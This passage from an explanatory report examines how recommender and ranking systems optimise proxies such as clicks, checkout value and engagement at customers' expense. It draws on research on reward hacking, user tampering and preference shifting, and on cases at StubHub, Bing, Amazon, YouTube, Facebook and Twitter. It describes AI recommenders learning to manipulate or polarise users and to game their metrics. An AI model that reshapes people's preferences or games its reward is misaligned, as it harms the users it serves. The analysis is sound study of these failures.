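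Real recommenders do not have a perfect model of their users to search, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. Algorithms that had to learn from past data had a much smaller effect. After training on an equal mix of data from both strategies, a ranker that scored each item separately reached a click rate of 20.1%, with 75% of clicks going to favourites. A ranker that considered the whole list together reached 20.3%, with 73%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can heavily manipulate real users, but they tested this on simulated users. They also counted clicks, which are free, and a shopper may look harder at the alternatives before paying £80.

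### What happens to the qualities a metric leaves out

Checkout value leaves out many things that customers care about, and often things that the shop's owners care about too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an omission of this kind does serious damage. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model makes these assumptions:

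- More of any attribute is better for the person.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The machine keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest value possible.
- The person never changes the proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

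They illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is

revenue² + quality² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and quality. The rows below show one path that the formula allows, using invented starting levels and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

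| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Halfway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer is better off at first, because the platform had neglected revenue and quality. Past the halfway point, each gain in the proxy does the designer more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising. A company that checked its results early would conclude that the proxy worked.

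The second theorem gives two conditions under which total utility can fall without limit. Changing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or unacceptable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition usually holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase.

A shop partly fits this model. Its page has a limited number of slots and its customers have limited money, so £12 spent on a warranty can't be spent on something else. But the model fits less well if the customer is the person whose utility counts, because it assumes that everything in the proxy is good for that person, and a higher bill is a cost to the customer. It fits an owner who wants both revenue and loyal customers but gives the recommender only revenue to maximise.

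The model does not account for the fact that shoppers also react to some of the omitted qualities. If a kettle looks flimsy, fewer people buy it, so checkout value already rewards a sturdy appearance. The pressure to cut quality therefore falls mainly on what shoppers cannot judge before they pay, such as whether the kettle will last three years.

Losses in a shop are also limited, because customers can leave without buying or return what they bought, and consumer law rules out the worst products. The first theorem would still apply, so hidden qualities would fall to the lowest level these protections allow. But a recommender chooses from a finite catalogue and rarely reaches the maximum of its metric, so a real shop may stop near the halfway row.

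Real companies also change their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can prevent the damage if, at each step, the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. The system must also move slowly enough for people to react, and must never waste resources. To use this approach, a shop would have to notice which qualities its customers were losing, but it does not measure those qualities.

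### Effort moves to what the shop measures

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort between N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. More effort on a quality improves it, with diminishing returns. The agent's behaviour reflects a weight for each quality:

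- weight on a measured quality = λ × its weight in the evaluation + (1 − λ) × its true importance
- weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × its true importance

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the goal it is meant to serve. The first term is zero for unmeasured qualities, so the agent puts less effort into them than it would in the ideal allocation. Wang and Huang call this an equilibrium because the agent is already doing the best it can with these weights. Fixing one fault in the evaluation therefore moves the distortion elsewhere, as long as something remains unmeasured.

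Suppose a shop's staff can work on how products look on the page or on how accurate the descriptions are. Both matter equally, and the result of each task grows with the square root of the effort, so the ideal is to divide the effort equally. Assume the shop measures only sales, and sales depend only on appearance. The evaluation then gives appearance its true importance but undervalues accuracy by a fraction λ. If λ is 0.5, 80% of the effort goes to appearance and the total value is 5% below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, 99% of the effort goes to appearance and the loss is 23%.

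Both models predict that unmeasured qualities suffer, but to different degrees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine optimises only the proxy, so it drives omitted attributes to the minimum. Wang and Huang's agent also gives some weight to the real goal, so neglect is partial. The second model seems closer to a company, where some of the staff who write product descriptions want them to be accurate regardless of sales. A ranking formula gives no weight to the real goal unless someone adds it, although the engineers who maintain the formula may care about that goal.

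Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. For example, a clearer photograph might both sell more kettles and give shoppers a better idea of their size. The distortion disappears only if every unmeasured quality benefits fully. They also list cases where the model does not apply, such as an evaluation that covers every quality or an agent that does not respond to evaluation.

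They describe their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, but they go too far in claiming that any single overall score leaves almost everything uncontrolled because it gives an agent only one dimension of feedback. A single score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion. The distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, and checkout value would still leave out much of what matters to the customer even if a shop split it into ten separate figures.

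Wang and Huang also use "reward hacking" more loosely than Laidlaw and colleagues do. They count any shortfall from the ideal allocation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues require the true reward to fall below its level under ordinary behaviour. A shop that moved from careless product pages to the 80–20 split above could be serving its customers better than before and still meet the looser definition. Wang and Huang report no experiments, so the size of the effect in any real system is unknown.

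### When recommendations change what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that the customer's wants are fixed. A recommender that deals with the same person many times can also change those wants, and doing so can be profitable.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shopper likes plain kitchenware and the shop takes an average of £15 per visit by showing it to her. If the shop shows her a designer range instead, it takes only £5 on each of the first three visits. By the fourth visit she has come to like the range, and the shop takes £28 on that visit and every later one. Over ten visits, plain kitchenware brings in £150 and the designer range £211.

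A system that maximises revenue from the current visit will never make this investment. Reinforcement learning can reward a system for the whole sequence, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks the value of each later visit:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.7, the plain range is still worth more (£49 against £40). With γ at 0.9, the designer range is worth more (£120 against £98), so a system can start to reshape tastes because an engineer changed one setting.

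*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of a person's preferences or opinions as part of a policy to raise long-term engagement. In the paper's causal diagram, a user's opinions affect what they click, but the system cannot observe those opinions directly. Its recommendations may change the user's opinions and, through them, its later rewards. The paper argues that no practical change to the data the system observes would easily remove this causal path.

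In a small simulation of political content, a recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a shop may not be able to avoid this by rewarding its recommender only for the current visit. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For instance, a news recommender built to predict clicks can improve its predictions by learning readers' interests better, but also by changing individual readers so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

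In one test, a system could give up half a point now to gain one point in the next round. It trained only on the current round's reward, so it should never have made the sacrifice, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to invest in the next round. Those that happened to invest tended to score better, so the selection process copied them, even though none was trained to plan ahead.

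A company that runs A/B tests selects versions of its site in a similar way. The analogy is loose, because a test usually compares two versions on the same pool of customers and ends after a few weeks. But in a long test, a version could win because it changed customers' tastes, even if its designers trained it to optimise only for the current visit.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. At each step a simulated user arrived, the system chose a topic for the top article, and the user clicked on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that type of user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

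Comparing systems of equal accuracy gives a more mixed result. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training in systems that were more than 60% accurate, but less in systems below that level. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simpler tests but not in the news recommender.

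If a person's preferences change, it is not obvious which ones to use when judging the recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) simulates two recommenders, one that only maximises its reward and one that is also penalised for shifting users' preferences, and scores both by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
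|---|---|---|
| Those users had after its recommendations | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised system looks better only when judged by the preferences it helped create. A shop that asked customers afterwards whether they liked their recommendations would get the favourable figure in the first row.

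Starting preferences are not always the right standard either, as another simulation by Zhu and colleagues shows. The platform had 100 documents on ten topics. In each of up to 20 rounds, the recommender picked one from ten drawn at random and showed it to a simulated user, who could click on it. Good documents kept users on the platform longer. A strategy that planned ahead got fewer clicks than a simple one in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Only 28% of its clicks went to users' original favourites, against 67% for the simple strategy. The planning strategy gained by moving users towards topics with better documents. Zhu and colleagues count this as manipulation, but some users might have welcomed it, just as Maria might be glad that a shop interested her in running watches.

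The last simulation used a user model fitted to recorded responses from players of NetEase games. On a scale from 0 (the user's favourites stayed the same) to 1 (they changed completely), the shift was 0.65 under a strategy that always followed the user's original tastes and 0.77 under one trained to maximise clicks. Most of the change therefore occurred without any attempt to raise clicks, but someone who only compared users' tastes before and after would have attributed all of it to the click-maximising strategy.

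None of these simulations shows that real shops change their customers' preferences in this way. In the toy environments, the researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations change people, and the systems then learned to exploit those rules. Most of the simulations also concern news or other media, where a person may see dozens of recommendations a day and pays nothing for each. If a customer buys a kettle only every eight years, a shop has little opportunity to shift their taste towards expensive kettles and profit from it later. Clothes, cosmetics and groceries would be better places to look for the effect, because the same customers return often enough for the shop to recover an early loss.

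## What have tests in shops and marketplaces found?

Companies run thousands of A/B tests and publish few of them. Two of the most detailed public accounts come from a ticket marketplace, which changed the design of a page, and a search engine, which changed its search results. Neither tested a recommender, so in both cases the company's own testing was the optimiser. Evidence about recommenders in shops comes mainly from researchers who record what a site displays, and from internal documents that the US government quotes in a lawsuit against Amazon.

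### StubHub's late fees

StubHub is a marketplace where people resell tickets to concerts and sports matches. At the time of the test, it charged buyers about 15% of the ticket price, plus any delivery cost. Its listings had included all charges since 2013, but in August 2015 StubHub tested listing tickets without fees and adding the fees at checkout. A ticket with a seller's price of $100 was listed at about $115 with fees included and at $100 without them.

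*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) analyses the results of the test, which covered several million users over about ten days. The site randomly assigned half of the users to each version and used cookies to remember which one a browser had. Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices. The researchers found two faults in the random assignment. Everyone who logged in during the first half hour saw the version with late fees, and so did slightly too many people with one combination of browser and operating system. The researchers excluded both groups, which left about two-thirds of the data, but the main results also hold with everyone included.

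| Measure over the whole test | Late fees compared with upfront fees |
|---|---|
| Revenue per user | +20.6% |
| Share of users who bought | +14.1% |
| Average spending per buyer | +5.4% |

When fees were shown late, more people bought tickets. Buyers also spent more because they chose more expensive tickets, though they bought slightly fewer seats each. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to the more expensive tickets. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also drew in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. In the researchers' model, these people choose cheaper tickets, which lowers the average price.

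StubHub recorded each step of a purchase, which shows where people dropped out. When fees were hidden at first, 28.0% of users clicked on a ticket, compared with 23.6% of those who saw full prices. At the final step, after the fee had appeared, 18.5% of the late-fee group paid, compared with 33.4% of the upfront group. Many people therefore objected to the fee, but not enough to offset the larger number who had reached the checkout. The tickets that the late-fee group first selected were about 19% more expensive than the upfront group's, but the gap had narrowed to about 7% by the time of purchase.

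Shoppers who disliked the total could go back and choose a cheaper ticket, but fewer than a quarter did. The listings still left out the fee, so anyone who went back had to work out each total or go through the checkout again.

Showing fees late had a slightly smaller effect on experienced users, raising revenue by about 15% among those with at least ten recorded visits, compared with about 22% among new users. On 1 September 2015, the day after the test ended, StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site, which allowed a second check on whether people learn to expect them. If they did, users who had already had ten days of fees shown late should have spent less than those who were new to the practice. Over the next three months, buyers from the two groups spent the same.

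All customers saw the fee before paying it, so it is not obvious what they lost. The upfront group is the best comparison because its members knew the full price while choosing. They bought less often and picked cheaper seats. If their choices show what informed customers want, about one in eight buyers in the late-fee group would not have bought a ticket had they known the full price from the start, and others would have chosen a cheaper one. But the more expensive seats near the stage are also better, and the study did not measure whether people were glad they went.

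The evidence from return visits is also inconclusive. Over the following year, buyers from the late-fee group were 3.3% less likely to abandon StubHub than buyers from the upfront group. Blake and colleagues advise caution, because buyers learn about a site's reliability as well as its fees. Among customers who had logged in before the test, the difference in return rates shrank to 0.65% and could easily have been due to chance. Everyone saw late fees from September onwards, so the two groups' experience differed for only ten days, and these figures cannot show how customers would have behaved if StubHub had kept its upfront prices.

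StubHub had run a smaller test in 2012, when it normally showed fees only at checkout. It displayed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and users were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches. With so few matches, the result falls just short of statistical significance. StubHub nevertheless displayed full prices from 2013 to 2015, and stopped immediately after the larger test.

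The StubHub case is a conflict of interest with customers rather than reward hacking in the strict sense, because no recommender was involved and, if StubHub's goal was revenue, it met that goal. But the effect could spread to a recommender. A model trained on purchases from the site that showed fees late would learn that people like more expensive seats, because its data would not show what they would have chosen if they had seen full prices from the start. After the switch, sellers also listed relatively more seats in the front rows.

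### Better metrics at Bing

The clearest case of a company's metrics improving as its product got worse is a programming error at Bing, which worsened search results and raised revenue per user by more than 30%. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) point out that if these metrics had been good guides, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose. They compare the error to a shop raising its prices. Revenue rises at first, but customers gradually move to competitors, and the average customer's lifetime value falls.

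An invented example shows why a short test misses the loss. Suppose each user has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. Worse results raise queries per session to 2.2 and the monthly total to 22. If users later get fed up and have only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, below where it started. A two-week test may capture the extra queries but not the later drop in sessions.

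Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. A session started with a query and ended after 30 minutes without activity. Rewarding fewer queries per session would have been flawed, because that number also falls when people give up. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count the tasks people brought to the search engine, but Bing had no good way to identify them. So sessions per user is also a proxy, although it is harder to raise by making the product worse.

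Sessions per user is also harder to measure. Most metrics become more precise the longer a test runs, but the margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrinks with time, so a company has to put more users into the test instead. Bing had plenty of users, but a small shop may not. If the shop's customers buy rarely, repeat purchases are also a very slow signal of whether the last recommendation was good.

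In another test, Microsoft engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, and recorded clicks rose even though people were not clicking more. Browsers often drop the message that records a click when the user moves to the next page, and in Safari more than half of these messages were sometimes lost. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. A team that rewarded recorded clicks would have rewarded a change that slowed the site without increasing actual clicks.

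Microsoft's property site, MSN Real Estate, tested six designs for its "Find a home" box, which sent visitors to partner sites in return for a referral fee. The winning design raised average revenue per user, the test's metric, by almost 10% because more people clicked. The design would have won on this metric even if the extra visitors had found nothing they wanted on the partners' sites, though there is no reason to think the new box was worse for house hunters.

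### Pop-ups and emails that pay at first

Linden, who built Amazon's cart recommendations, recalled that pop-up adverts also won A/B tests there. They raised revenue in the very short term, so Amazon kept them on the site for months. It removed them once it could show that they made customers less happy and reduced revenue in the long run. Linden gives no figures and does not explain how Amazon measured these long-run effects.

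Unlike StubHub's practice of showing fees late, Amazon's pop-ups eventually hurt the company as well as its customers. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of direct alignment, and Amazon had a reason to correct it once it had the evidence. But the tests Amazon used to approve the pop-ups gave quick results, while the evidence against them took months to gather. A company that reviews its decisions less carefully could easily keep such a change permanently.

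Marketing emails create a similar problem if a shop scores each campaign on the money that people spend after clicking through. That score can never fall below zero, so every extra email looks either useful or harmless. The cost appears when people unsubscribe, because the shop loses the chance to sell to them later. A fuller score would subtract it:

campaign value = profit from purchases − (number who unsubscribe × future profit lost per person)

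Suppose an email earns £5,000 in profit and 500 people unsubscribe. If each of them would have brought in another £12 through later emails, the campaign loses £1,000 overall, but at £8 each it makes £1,000. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a campaign counts as profitable can depend on the shop's estimate of what it loses with each unsubscribe.

Counting unsubscribes protects the shop from annoying its customers too much, but it does less to protect customers who stay on the list and buy things they regret, because their purchases raise the score.

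### Sales a recommender causes

The click-through score for emails has a second fault, which it shares with many measures of recommenders. It gives the email credit for purchases that customers would have made without it. A shop may similarly credit its recommender with every sale that follows a click on a recommendation. These are attributed sales. The sales that the recommender causes are the ones that would not have happened otherwise:

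caused sales = sales with recommendations − sales without them

A recommender can raise the sales attributed to it by showing people what they were about to buy anyway. Suppose 1,000 shoppers have each put a tent in their cart, and the shop has one slot to recommend either a sleeping mat or a head torch, each priced at £20. Assume that everyone who buys the recommended item does so by clicking on the recommendation.

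| | Sleeping mat | Head torch |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who buy it if the shop recommends it | 100 | 40 |
| Shoppers who buy it anyway | 90 | 10 |
| Attributed sales | £2,000 | £800 |
| Caused sales | £200 | £600 |

The mat is by far the better choice when judged by attributed sales. But total sales of mats and torches are £2,200 if the shop recommends the mat and £2,600 if it recommends the torch. Most people who need a mat already know they need one, but many had not thought about finding their way around in the dark.

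Ranking by the probability of purchase has the same problem, since a shopper is more likely to buy the mat. To avoid it, the shop would have to rank items by how much a recommendation changes that probability. It can measure the change only by sometimes leaving an item out of the recommendations and recording who buys it anyway. An A/B test can also reveal the problem, but only if it compares the two groups' total spending rather than just their spending through recommendations.

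This reward hacking harms the shop more than its customers. The recommender gets a higher score while the shop earns £400 less than it could have, and a team whose bonus depends on attributed sales may not want to find this out. Customers mainly miss the chance to discover the torch.

The same caution applies to figures on how often people follow recommendations. Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, cite estimates by other researchers that recommendations lead to 30% of page views on Amazon and four in five of the films people watch on Netflix. These figures measure how people reached a page or film, not how much their choices would change without recommendations. Someone who clicks on a recommended phone case might otherwise have searched for one.

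Measuring caused sales correctly would still not protect the customer. In the earlier kettle warranty example, the offer in the cart caused every warranty sale, and each buyer lost £9. A shop that switched from attributed to caused sales would stop wasting slots on things people buy anyway. It might fill them with things people would buy only if someone suggested them, such as the forgotten torch and the useless warranty.

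### Which products Amazon recommends

Chen and Tsai studied Amazon's recommender from outside the company. Amazon sells its own stock and also charges other companies a commission of around 15% to sell on its site. It can earn more from selling its own stock, which gives it a reason to steer customers. Suppose two phone cases cost £40 each, and Amazon earns a £6 commission on another seller's case and a £10 margin on its own. If 5% of shoppers would buy the other seller's case and 4% would buy Amazon's, Amazon earns an average of 30p each time it displays the other seller's case and 40p each time it displays its own. It therefore earns more by recommending its own case, even though fewer shoppers would buy it.

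Chen and Tsai studied "Frequently Bought Together", a box on a product's page that suggests up to two other products to buy with it. The suggestions depend on the product, not on the shopper's history. They recorded the suggestions five times, typically about ten days apart, for 6.7 million products, covering nearly everything on the site with more than 100 customer reviews.

Products sold by Amazon were 23.6% more likely to be recommended than products of similar price and popularity sold only by other companies. Among the most popular tenth of products, those sold by Amazon received 90% more recommendations. But Amazon might choose to stock products that go well with others, so this comparison does not prove that it favours the products it sells.

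The researchers therefore looked at what happened when Amazon ran out of stock. Many products have several sellers on the same page, so customers could still buy the identical product from another company. Its appeal as a companion to other products should have changed little, but its chance of being recommended fell by 8 percentage points. The estimate accounts for changes in price and sales at the time, whose effects seem too small to explain the drop. A 20% change in either moved the chance by only about 0.3 points.

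Slower delivery is another possible explanation, since customers may be less keen on a product that Amazon can't ship itself. Chen and Tsai tested this by looking at products that other companies sell but Amazon stores and delivers, and found that Amazon still favoured the products it sold itself. They also found that the arrival or departure of other sellers made no significant difference. Together, these checks make a good case that the seller's identity affects the recommendation.

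They then measured how well the recommendations worked by how closely the sales of two products moved together when Amazon linked them. Links to products that Amazon sold were significantly less effective than links to other companies' products, which is consistent with Amazon's products taking places from better matches. This is the nearest thing to evidence that steering hurts customers, but it is indirect because the researchers could not see individual purchases or ask anyone whether the suggestions were useful.

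The study can't show how the preference arose. Amazon's engineers may have written a rule that favours the company's own stock, or a model may have learned the preference from a reward that includes profit. Steering was stronger in the categories where recommendations had more effect on sales, which fits either explanation. The stock test also left out products that only Amazon sells, including its private-label goods, because nobody else could supply them when Amazon ran out. The findings come from a May 2021 draft and describe Amazon's site at that time.

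### Profit in Amazon's search ranking

A similar dispute about Amazon's search results began with The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019), which relied on people familiar with the project. According to a summary by the trade outlet PYMNTS, Amazon had changed its ranking the year before to favour products that were more profitable for it, including its own brands. The retail division wanted the change, but the programmers who ran the search algorithm reportedly opposed it because they thought it went against the company's principle of putting the customer first.

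Amazon denied this. In a statement that Search Engine Land quoted, it said it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability, and that it features the products customers will want, whoever makes them. It added that, like any store, it considers the profitability of the products it lists and features, but that this is only one metric and not a key driver.

The two halves of that statement are compatible, because a shop can weigh profit when it decides what to stock or promote without using it to rank search results. Even so, a ranking model can favour profitable products without any input called "profit", for example if engineers choose between versions of the model by how much money each makes. The Journal's claim remains unproven, because its sources were anonymous and no outsider has tested the ranking formula itself.

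If the report is right, people changed the target on purpose, and the engineers objected to the new target itself.

### Irrelevant adverts and the case against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail. A less redacted version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), released that November, quotes many internal Amazon documents about adverts in search results. The quotations are one side's selection, and some of the most useful numbers are still redacted.

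Amazon sells advertising space in its search results. Internally, it called adverts with little or no relevance to the search "defects". One executive collected examples, including a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt advertised in a search for a Seahawks one, and bottles of deer urine in a search for water bottles. The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told his managers to "accept more defects" so that Amazon could show more adverts, and that senior executives rejected limits based on relevance.

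Amazon reportedly used experiments to inform its decisions about advertising. According to the FTC, the company found that overall profit rose even when the rate of irrelevant adverts went up. Its staff also found that heavier advertising made people less likely to buy and more likely to abandon a search, but judged that advertising revenue vastly outweighed the loss in the short term.

The result of such a test depends on the metric. Suppose 1,000 searches without adverts lead to 100 purchases, at an average price of £40 and a profit of £4 each. With adverts, purchases fall to 97, but the average price rises to £42 and advertisers pay £60 for clicks. For simplicity, assume that the profit on each sale stays at £4.

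| Metric | Without adverts | With adverts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100 | 97 | Without |
| Checkout value | £4,000 | £4,074 | With |
| Total profit | £400 | £448 | With |

Of these three metrics, only the number of purchases gives a sign that fewer people found what they wanted. Checkout value doesn't reveal the loss, because those who still buy pay more. The higher price in the example is based on another FTC claim. In 2018, Amazon's economists reportedly found that the typical sponsored result cost more than the ordinary results next to it, and that this difference raised the average selling price across the site. The complaint doesn't give the size of the difference, so readers can't tell how much more customers paid. Some of the more expensive products may also have been better.

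Amazon later added a "cost of defect" to the auction in which advertisers bid for places. Like the charge applied when people unsubscribe from emails, it adds a previously omitted harm to the system's calculations. But the FTC alleges that Amazon set it to make the most money from the auctions. Such a charge would remove an irrelevant advert only when the advert cost Amazon more than the advertiser paid. It would not count shoppers' wasted time unless they bought less as a result.

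The FTC also claims that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on other products. That figure has the same weakness as attributed sales. It does not show how many clicks an advert adds, because companies may advertise their most attractive products and the adverts occupy the best positions.

Another allegation concerns a box of expert recommendations on Amazon's search page, which displayed products that independent reviewers such as the New York Times's Wirecutter had picked as the best. After Amazon bought Ring, a maker of video doorbells, Ring's staff complained that the box recommended competitors. The head of search objected to giving Ring special treatment. According to the FTC, Amazon then blocked certain competing products from the box, and where Amazon sold its own product, it displayed the box only if the experts had recommended that product. If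 this is accurate, managers overrode the recommender with a rule and it did not learn to mislead anyone, though shoppers could not tell that some of the experts' choices were missing.

Amazon rejects the FTC's account of the adverts. Its spokesman told the trade publication Marketing Dive that the claim about accepting defects was "grossly misleading and taken out of context". He cited research by the market-research firm Kantar, in which most consumers described Amazon's adverts as relevant and useful. The research is some evidence that the site is not full of useless adverts, but their number could have grown even if most adverts were useful. Respondents also cannot judge the cheaper products that the adverts pushed out of sight.

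The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pushing sellers to use its delivery service. It cites the adverts as evidence of monopoly power, not as an offence in themselves, arguing that a company with real competitors could not make its service worse and still profit. A verdict might therefore not settle whether the adverts harmed shoppers.

In 2024 the judge let the case go ahead but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The trial was then due in October 2026, but according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, it will now start on 29 March 2027. Koenig (2026), in *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, reports that the judge refused in October to delay it, despite a possible overlap with a separate case in California.

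Amazon has asked the judge to drop the claims about its delivery business and about Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC says that Project Nessie raised prices on products where it predicted that other shops would follow. Amazon says that the project was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project years ago. In late November 2026, each side opposed the other's attempts to narrow the case (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

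## What happened when media platforms optimised for engagement?

Most media platforms earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so their recommenders usually maximise engagement instead of checkout value. More is publicly known about these recommenders than about those used by shops, because YouTube and Facebook have explained several changes of metric, a former employee leaked Facebook's internal research, and outside researchers can use browser extensions to record or rearrange what people see.

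### YouTube: clicks, watch time, surveys

The earliest recommenders asked people for their opinions. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, a system called GroupLens collected single-keystroke ratings of discussion posts in the mid-1990s, and Netflix began with star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. People don't always value what they click on, and clickbait exploits this.

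YouTube's ranking originally rewarded views. A view counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds, which gave uploaders a reason to use misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. One has a misleading thumbnail, and 200 people click on it but leave after an average of 20 seconds. The other has an accurate one, and 80 people click and watch for an average of five minutes. The misleading video gets more views, but only about 67 minutes of watch time compared with the other's 400.

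Watch time has its own weaknesses. A padded video can collect more of it than a short one with the same information, and people can watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, which it described in a 2021 account of its recommender. It asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video earned four or five. YouTube had in effect returned to ratings, but most viewers never answer the surveys, so a model predicts what they would have said. Partnership on AI warns that some people are more likely to answer surveys than others, which can skew the predictions.

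### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company said it was accepting this loss of engagement for the sake of its users' well-being.

Facebook still had to turn the phrase into a number. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal, which published the weights in 2021. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Leaving out some adjustments for how well people knew each other:

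score = likes + 5 × (reactions + plain reshares) + 30 × substantial comments

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a friend's baby gets 100 likes and three substantial comments, and scores 190 points. A post about immigration gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 25 substantial comments from people arguing with each other, and scores 860, because the formula gives comments in an argument the same weight as friendly ones.

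Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. These parties were adapting to a ranking, as online sellers do when they rewrite product descriptions.

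Facebook fixed some of this in 2020, when it stopped using predicted reshares to boost posts about politics and health and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to the Journal, however, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the reshare change to other topics if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions. The company had introduced that metric as a proxy for well-being, and was now weighing it against a change that its staff believed would make the feed healthier.

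Facebook, now called Meta, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divides had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. One of its executives added that people will exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook has a team to deal with it. The company's point about divisions answered a broader charge than its staff's complaint that the formula rewarded anger, which could be true even if Facebook contributed little to polarisation overall.

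### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Leaked documents are only a selection of a company's records, and an angry feed may reflect whom a person follows. On YouTube, for example, later studies found that many viewers of extreme videos arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, although critics had blamed the platform's recommendations. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from its users' own choices. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

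In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported how its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also answered questions about the politics of any tweet they considered political.

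The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Ranked compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
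| Hostility towards a political opponent | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

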